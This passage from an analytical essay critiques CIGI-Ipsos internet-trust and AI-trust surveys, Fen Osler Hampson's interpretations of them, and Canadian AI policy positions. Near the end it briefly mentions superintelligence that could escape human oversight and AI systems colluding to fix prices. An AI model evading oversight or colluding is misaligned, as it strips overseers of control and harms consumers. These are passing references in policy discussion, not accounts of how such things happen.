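Hampson and Jardine wrote that 57% "chose" the multistakeholder option. The press release, Ipsos' *83% of Global Internet Users Believe Affordable Access to the Internet Should...* (2014), which gave Hampson as a contact, said the same. But respondents rated each of the six bodies separately and could trust all of them. The totals add up to 293%, so the average respondent trusted nearly three. *One Internet* makes a similar mistake when it contrasts the 57% with the 47% who supposedly wanted their government "alone" in charge. The question did not mention governments acting alone, and someone who trusts their government to play an important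 role may be happy for others to play one too.

The wording probably also helped the combined body, since it was the only option described as representing "the interests and will of ordinary citizens", which is hard to object to. Even so, it led the engineers by only three points and came first in just ten of the 24 places. Support ranged from 79% in India to 29% in Japan. People in China, Tunisia, Sweden and Japan rated their own governments higher, and South Koreans preferred the UN. With about 1,000 respondents in each place, some of these gaps are too small to mean much, but the results don't suggest a worldwide preference for one model.

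The second poll is better evidence for the general idea of shared control. Ipsos questioned 24,143 users in late 2015, according to the Benton Institute's *2016 CIGI-Ipsos Global Survey on Internet Security and Trust* (2016). This time Ipsos asked who should help make and enforce new rules on the use of personal data. Hampson and Jardine reported that majorities wanted each group on the list to take part, from technical bodies to ordinary citizens, and that 85% thought governments should work with companies, civil society, technologists and academics against cyber threats. But respondents gave up nothing by favouring cooperation, and Ipsos didn't ask them whose view should prevail when these groups disagree.

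The polls show that many people were open to the idea of a combined body, which matters for an institution that relies on voluntary cooperation. They don't show that such a body would govern well, because people can trust an institution that performs badly, and few respondents can have had much experience of one like this. The polls also didn't test whether inclusiveness increases trust, as Hampson and Jardine's argument requires. Testing that would mean comparing trust in similar decisions by more and less inclusive bodies, or trust in a body before and after it became more inclusive.

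The transfer of US oversight is stronger evidence, since a very mixed group reached a workable decision on something important. But the task was narrow, and the US government had set the conditions and could reject the result. People in disputes over surveillance or censorship seldom agree on a goal. In Hampson and Jardine's own example, Microsoft made Windows 10 more secure partly by collecting more information about how people used it, but users want both security and privacy. Including everyone in the decision may make a compromise more acceptable, but it doesn't settle what the compromise should be.

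### A self-appointed commission

Nobody elected the commissioners or asked them to speak for internet users. On the day of the launch, a participant in an online discussion asked how the commission was connected with a high-level panel linked to ICANN's chief executive. Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar then at Syracuse University, replied in *CIGI and Chatham House launch Global Commission on Internet Governance* (2014) that there was no connection. He argued that the field had no settled institutions, so anyone could start a private initiative. Such initiatives were bound to be self-appointed, and none had a "monopoly on authority". In his view, CIGI and Chatham House had as much right to propose principles as anybody else.

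This is a good defence of the commission's right to publish its views, but not a reason to follow them. The objection is stronger by the commission's own standard. If trust depends on who takes part in a decision, people left out of the commission had some reason to distrust its advice. They could express opinions through polls and public consultation, but the commissioners decided what to do with those opinions.

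The commission's leadership was also Western. Bildt was Swedish, the deputy chair and Hampson were Canadian, Lewis was British and DeNardis was American. The commission had a member from Hong Kong but none from mainland China or Russia, although it saw those two governments' approach as one of the main threats to the open internet. This made it easier for the commissioners to agree on a report, but they then had more difficulty persuading the governments that most needed persuading. The commissioners admitted that the struggle for power between states was too large a subject for them and urged others to take it up.

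Hampson recognised the danger that people in developing countries would see internet governance as dominated by Western interests. He pointed out that eight of the 29 commissioners came from the developing world and said that they had kept internet access prominent on the agenda. *One Internet* contains 15 recommendations on access. Several research papers were by African or Latin American authors, and the polls covered Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Tunisia, which surveys of internet users often leave out because they are expensive to reach. This fairly answers the charge that the commission ignored poorer countries, but not concerns about who led it.

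### Hampson's own assessment

In his report to the IDRC, which he revised in March 2018, Hampson called the project highly successful overall, as grant holders usually do. But he also wrote, with unusual frankness for such a report, that it was "not clear" how much the commission's work had influenced government policy. He could find no "smoking gun", meaning a policy that would not have happened without that work.

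Hampson could measure the attention the commission received. The commission and its research appeared in at least 1,825 media stories in 68 countries, and readers had viewed *One Internet* more than 11,000 times by March 2017. The research papers had more than 81,000 views, but he disclosed that nearly 38,000 came from Google advertisements for a single paper. Readers had downloaded the papers about 12,000 times, an average of roughly 240 downloads per paper. Developing countries accounted for 58% of traffic to the papers including the advertised one, but only 23% excluding it.

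Hampson also thought the commission had tried to cover too much. It competed with specialists on every subject, and new disputes over encryption, the transfer of US oversight and free but limited internet services kept arising while it worked. Many had passed before it could affect them, and he conceded that it "at times chased issues rather than leading the pack". He advised future projects to settle their scope early and not to spend too much time on current news.

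## From surveys of internet trust to public views on AI

The polls that CIGI commissioned for the GCIG continued after the commission reported. Ipsos ran five rounds of the CIGI-Ipsos survey up to 2019, by which time the Internet Society, a non-profit, and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, had become partners. In 2021, Hampson led a successor survey from Carleton with Sean Simpson of Ipsos. In 2025, the two worked on another round with Paul Samson, CIGI's president, which included questions about AI.

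| | 2019 round | 2021 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | December 2018 to February 2019 | November 2021 | February to March 2025 |
| Countries and territories | 25 | 20 | 16 |
| Internet users | 25,229 | 14,519 | 13,515 |
| Method | Online in 21, face to face in 4 | Online | Online |
| Upper age limit | 64 | 74 | 74 |
| Trust the internet | 74% | 63% | 67% |
| Concerned about online privacy | 78% | 79% | 84% |

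Most respondents to the 2019 survey answered online through Ipsos' standing panel. In Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Tunisia, Ipsos interviewed people in person, and it did not interview anyone by telephone in any country. *Internet Security & Trust* (2019) explains that online polling was difficult in those four countries and that the questionnaire was long, taking about ten minutes online and twenty or more face to face.

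The main measure of trust was whether people agreed with the statement "Overall, I trust the Internet". In 2019, 92% of respondents in China agreed, compared with 51% in Japan. The Internet Society's *The State of User Privacy and Trust Online* points out that respondents may not all have meant the same thing by trust. Some may trust a network because it is free, and others because the authorities control it and it is predictable.

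Small changes to the questionnaire may also affect the results considerably. When Ipsos first included the statement in 2017, 56% agreed, and a year later 73% did. The Internet Society thought part of the difference could be because respondents in 2017 had just answered extra questions about censorship and surveillance, which might have made them more distrustful.

### An early question about algorithms

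The 2019 round also covered bias in algorithms. Some of the examples, such as facial recognition, were AI systems, although Ipsos didn't present this as a question about AI. For each use of algorithms in the survey, fewer than half of respondents had at least some confidence that the algorithms were unbiased. The June 2019 news release, which Price (2019) reproduced in *2019 CIGI-Ipsos Global Survey on Internet Security and Trust Published*, gave figures of 47% for facial recognition, 46% for search engines, 34% for predictive policing (forecasting crime from past data) and 32% for social media feeds. People in richer economies tended to be less confident.

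Respondents without confidence most often mentioned a lack of transparency, a belief that the algorithms were exploitative by design, and the absence of a human from the decision. Those with confidence mentioned objectivity and the absence of a human, whose emotions might cloud the decision. Keeping a person involved, a common proposal for making AI more trustworthy, might therefore reassure people who lack confidence but worry those who have it.

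The GCIG had complained about secret algorithms in 2016, and these answers suggest that many users shared its concern. The answers don't show whether the algorithms were biased, which few users could have known. In the release, Hampson commented on people's discomfort with social media companies and their power, not on algorithms.

### The fall in trust after 2019

In the next round, 63% of users said they trusted the internet, down 11 percentage points from 2019. The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a Canadian public funding body, paid for the study, and The New Institute released it a year after the fieldwork. In the release, Ipsos' *Global survey shows shrinking trust in the Internet* (2022), Hampson described "a steady global erosion of user trust" and attributed it to worries about data privacy and security.

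The headline figure compares different sets of countries, since only 17 took part in both rounds. China, Egypt, Hong Kong, Italy, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia and Tunisia dropped out, while Israel, Singapore and Spain joined. Leaving out China alone would lower a simple average of the 2019 results by slightly less than a point. Ipsos also raised the upper age limit by ten years, and in 2019 the oldest group was eight points less trusting than the youngest.

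The switch to online interviews may have mattered even more in Kenya. The share of Kenyans who said they were concerned about their online privacy rose from 44% in 2019, when interviews were in person, to 93% in 2021, when they were online. A different mix of respondents, or people answering differently without an interviewer present, is a more likely explanation than such a large change in opinion in under three years. Kenya's 11-point fall in trust is therefore hard to interpret.

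Even so, trust did fall in many places, though 11 points is only a rough estimate of the overall decline. It dropped by 26 points in Poland, 18 in Brazil, 14 in Canada, 12 in the United States, and 10 in both India and Sweden. Ipsos polled all six online both times, so changes in the countries surveyed or the polling method cannot explain these declines. They are also too large to be ordinary sampling error, which Ipsos put at 3.5 points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500. In Japan, the exception, trust rose by seven points.

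The evidence for Hampson's explanation is weaker. Concern about privacy barely changed, from 78% in 2019 to 79% in 2021, while trust fell sharply. The jump in Kenya alone would add more than two points to a 20-country average. Privacy may still matter, since people who were already worried could have become more worried, but the headline figures don't show that it caused the fall. The erosion wasn't "steady" either. Trust rose between 2017 and 2018, stayed level in 2019, and then fell at some point before November 2021, a period that included the start of the pandemic.

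Hampson also said that giving people control over their own data had broad support and was vital to restoring trust. The evidence is stronger for the first claim. When asked which policies would be effective in improving trust, 65% of respondents chose protecting users' privacy and 62% chose letting users control their data, but the policies people expect to restore their trust may not actually restore it. Hampson returned to user control when he wrote about AI.

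### The 2025 survey on AI

Ipsos conducted the Carleton-CIGI-Ipsos survey online between 21 February and 7 March 2025. It covered 16 countries: Canada, the United States, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina in the Americas; France, Germany, Italy and Great Britain in Europe; Kenya and South Africa in Africa; and India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea and Australia in the Asia-Pacific region. Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025) published the main results that October in a slide deck, *Click, Trust, Rule*.

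Ipsos asked, "To what extent do you trust AI and the various forms of AI?" and defined each form. Narrow AI does specific tasks as well as people or better, but cannot learn or operate independently. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs at about a human level on most tasks. Artificial superintelligence surpasses human knowledge and abilities on nearly all tasks. Respondents also said whether AI would increase or decrease things such as productivity and personal privacy, and whether they agreed that "My government needs to do more to regulate AI". The regional results below come from the tables in Ipsos (2025).

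| | All 16 countries | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Latin America | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI overall | 52% | 76% | 57% | 59% | 41% | 31% |
| Trust narrow AI | 51% | 73% | 52% | 52% | 44% | 36% |
| Trust AGI | 46% | 71% | 51% | 51% | 35% | 27% |
| Trust superintelligence | 40% | 64% | 46% | 43% | 28% | 21% |
| Think AI will reduce personal privacy | 39% | 33% | 31% | 39% | 46% | 51% |
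| Want government to do more to regulate AI | 82% | 86% | 81% | 80% | 81% | 80% |

Trust varied more by where people lived than by the kind of AI. Respondents in Africa trusted superintelligence, which none of them had used, about twice as much as North Americans trusted AI in general. But the African sample was only about 1,000 internet users in Kenya and South Africa. The overall figures give each country the same weight, so India counts no more than Australia, and the averages don't estimate what the world's internet users think.

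People expected AI to have economic benefits, though not for everyone. Some 58% thought it would raise productivity and 46% thought it would increase economic growth, but 56% expected a wider gap between those who use technology well and those who don't. More people expected AI to increase social inequality and poverty (39%) than to reduce them (14%).

The 82% who want more regulation include a large majority in every region, but the question was easy to agree with because it mentioned no drawbacks, such as slower or more expensive services, and no particular rules. People who want a law against deepfakes and people who want to ban the most powerful systems could both agree with it. About half of the 82% agreed only "somewhat".

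### "Steer", not "halt"

Hampson's fullest statement on AI is *Ipsos Global Survey* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025), an article he wrote with his two co-investigators for Policy Magazine, a Canadian public affairs magazine. The three argued that fear is a natural response to a new technology and that the task is to steer progress rather than halt it. They compared AI with the car, which people could adopt in large numbers only once there were traffic laws and speed limits. For AI they proposed ethical audits, oversight of algorithms and international cooperation, but did not say who should carry these out or what should happen to a system that fails an audit.

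The article is less accurate than the slides. It puts trust in AI below a third in both North America and Western Europe, but the Western European figure is 41%, as CIGI's news release of the same day, *Another Snowden Moment* (2025), reports. The article also refers to opinion in "the Middle East and Africa", although the survey included no Middle Eastern country. It describes 84% of people as "deeply concerned" about online privacy, when 37% were very concerned and 47% somewhat concerned.

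Hampson and colleagues reported that concern about privacy had risen by 11 points since 2021, based on a 2021 figure of 73%, but the figure in the 2022 release was 79%. In the 14 countries that took part both times, the average rose from about 80% to 85%, so the true increase was probably about five points. The reported recovery in trust from 63% to 67% also compares different sets of countries, and trust was still below its 2019 level of 74%.

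The article's explanations of the regional gap are plausible but largely untested. Hampson and colleagues thought that people in emerging economies associate AI with better access to health care and financial services, while people in richer ones associate it with lost jobs, bias and disinformation. The published results include no question about jobs, health care or financial services. They do cover bias, with 36% of respondents expecting AI to increase discrimination. The closest question to disinformation asked about the distinction between truth and lies. 27% expected AI to reduce that distinction, and 41% expected AI to increase it.

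### Is this another Snowden moment?

The article's main argument is an analogy with the Snowden disclosures. In the news release, Hampson said "we are seeing history repeat itself" and that people want technology that works for them without taking away their privacy or sense of control. In the article, he and his co-authors said the internet "survived its Snowden moment" because societies found that privacy and openness could coexist, through better accountability and greater user awareness and control. They expected the same of AI.

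The surveys can't confirm that trust fell after the disclosures, because CIGI began polling in 2014, a year after them, and Ipsos didn't ask about overall trust until 2017. The closest evidence is from the first poll, in which 64% said they were more concerned about their online privacy than a year before. That share fell to 52% by 2018, which fits a shock that wore off. It could equally mean that people who were already very worried had little room to become more so, as the Internet Society suggested.

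The second half has more serious problems. The largest fall in trust in the series came between 2019 and 2021, six to eight years after Snowden's disclosures, when any improvement in accountability should have had time to work. In 2022 Hampson warned that trust was eroding and needed to be restored. If accountability and user control had already brought the internet through its crisis, it is hard to see why trust fell so far. If those reforms came later, the 2025 results are weak evidence that they worked, because trust had recovered only part of the loss and concern about privacy had risen.

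Survey results from Europe give Hampson's view some support. The European Union passed a strict data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation, shortly after the 2016 round. Between then and 2019, the share of Europeans who said their privacy concerns had grown over the previous year fell from 50% to 40%, while elsewhere it fell only from 59% to 57%. The law may have reassured Europeans, although other things also changed in those years.

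The survey doesn't show that people generally expect to lose control to AI either. The article warns that an "erosion of perceived control" could do as much damage as Snowden's leaks. But when Ipsos asked how AI would affect people's control over their own lives, 31% expected an increase, 31% a reduction and 39% no effect. North Americans were more pessimistic, and only 20% expected more control. The Snowden analogy fits opinion on privacy in North America and Europe much better than it fits opinion on AI across the 16 countries.

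The analogy also covers only some of AI's dangers. Laws, courts and encryption can restrain the kind of surveillance that Snowden exposed, but they would be less useful against a system that people could no longer control. The article mentions such a loss of control only in passing, as one of the "dystopian visions" that terms such as superintelligence bring to mind, and does not assess how likely it is.

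Hampson has published little on AI. The Policy Magazine article, which he wrote with two co-authors, appears to be his only one on the subject from 2025 or 2026. He seems to have written nothing on catastrophic risk or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. This isn't evidence that he thinks the risks are small.

### Two other positions in Canada

The campaign group ControlAI wants Canada to help prohibit superintelligence, which its *Campaign Statement* defines partly by an ability to escape human oversight. The statement accepts that many AI systems are harmless but calls for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, citing warnings from scientists and heads of AI companies that AI could cause human extinction. According to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*, more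 than 30 members of parliament and senators from several parties backed the Canadian campaign at its launch, days before the federal government released its AI strategy in 2026.

The agreement would be based on "trust but verify", though the statement doesn't explain how. The GCIG had rejected a ban on cyber weapons because nobody could verify it. A ban on superintelligence might be easier to verify, since training the largest models takes big data centres, but countries would still have to agree on what counts as superintelligence.

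Daniel Schwanen, senior vice-president of the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, worries more about overly cautious rules. In *The Timidity Danger in AI Regulation*, Schwanen (2025) argued that Canada needs commercial success with AI to improve its poor productivity. He wanted regulators to prevent clearly specified harms, such as deepfakes or AI systems that collude to fix prices, and otherwise to leave room for experiment. He also wanted public bodies to remove identifying details from the personal data they hold and share it with researchers and companies. These are his own views, as the institute takes no corporate positions.

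Hampson and Schwanen agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Both want AI development to continue under rules that protect privacy. They disagree about how much checking should happen before anyone has done harm. Hampson and his co-authors think audits and oversight help AI spread by making people willing to use it. Schwanen thinks rules designed to anticipate every harm will discourage useful products.

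The disagreement with ControlAI is over whether governments can safely learn from mistakes. Traffic laws developed as people saw what cars did, and Europe tightened its privacy law after years of experience with the internet. Hampson's comparisons with these laws depend on AI allowing the same kind of correction, as does Schwanen's preference for experiment. ControlAI thinks superintelligence would not allow this, because people might lose the ability to correct it. A government could follow Hampson's advice on most AI and ControlAI's on superintelligence, but Hampson hasn't said whether he would support that.
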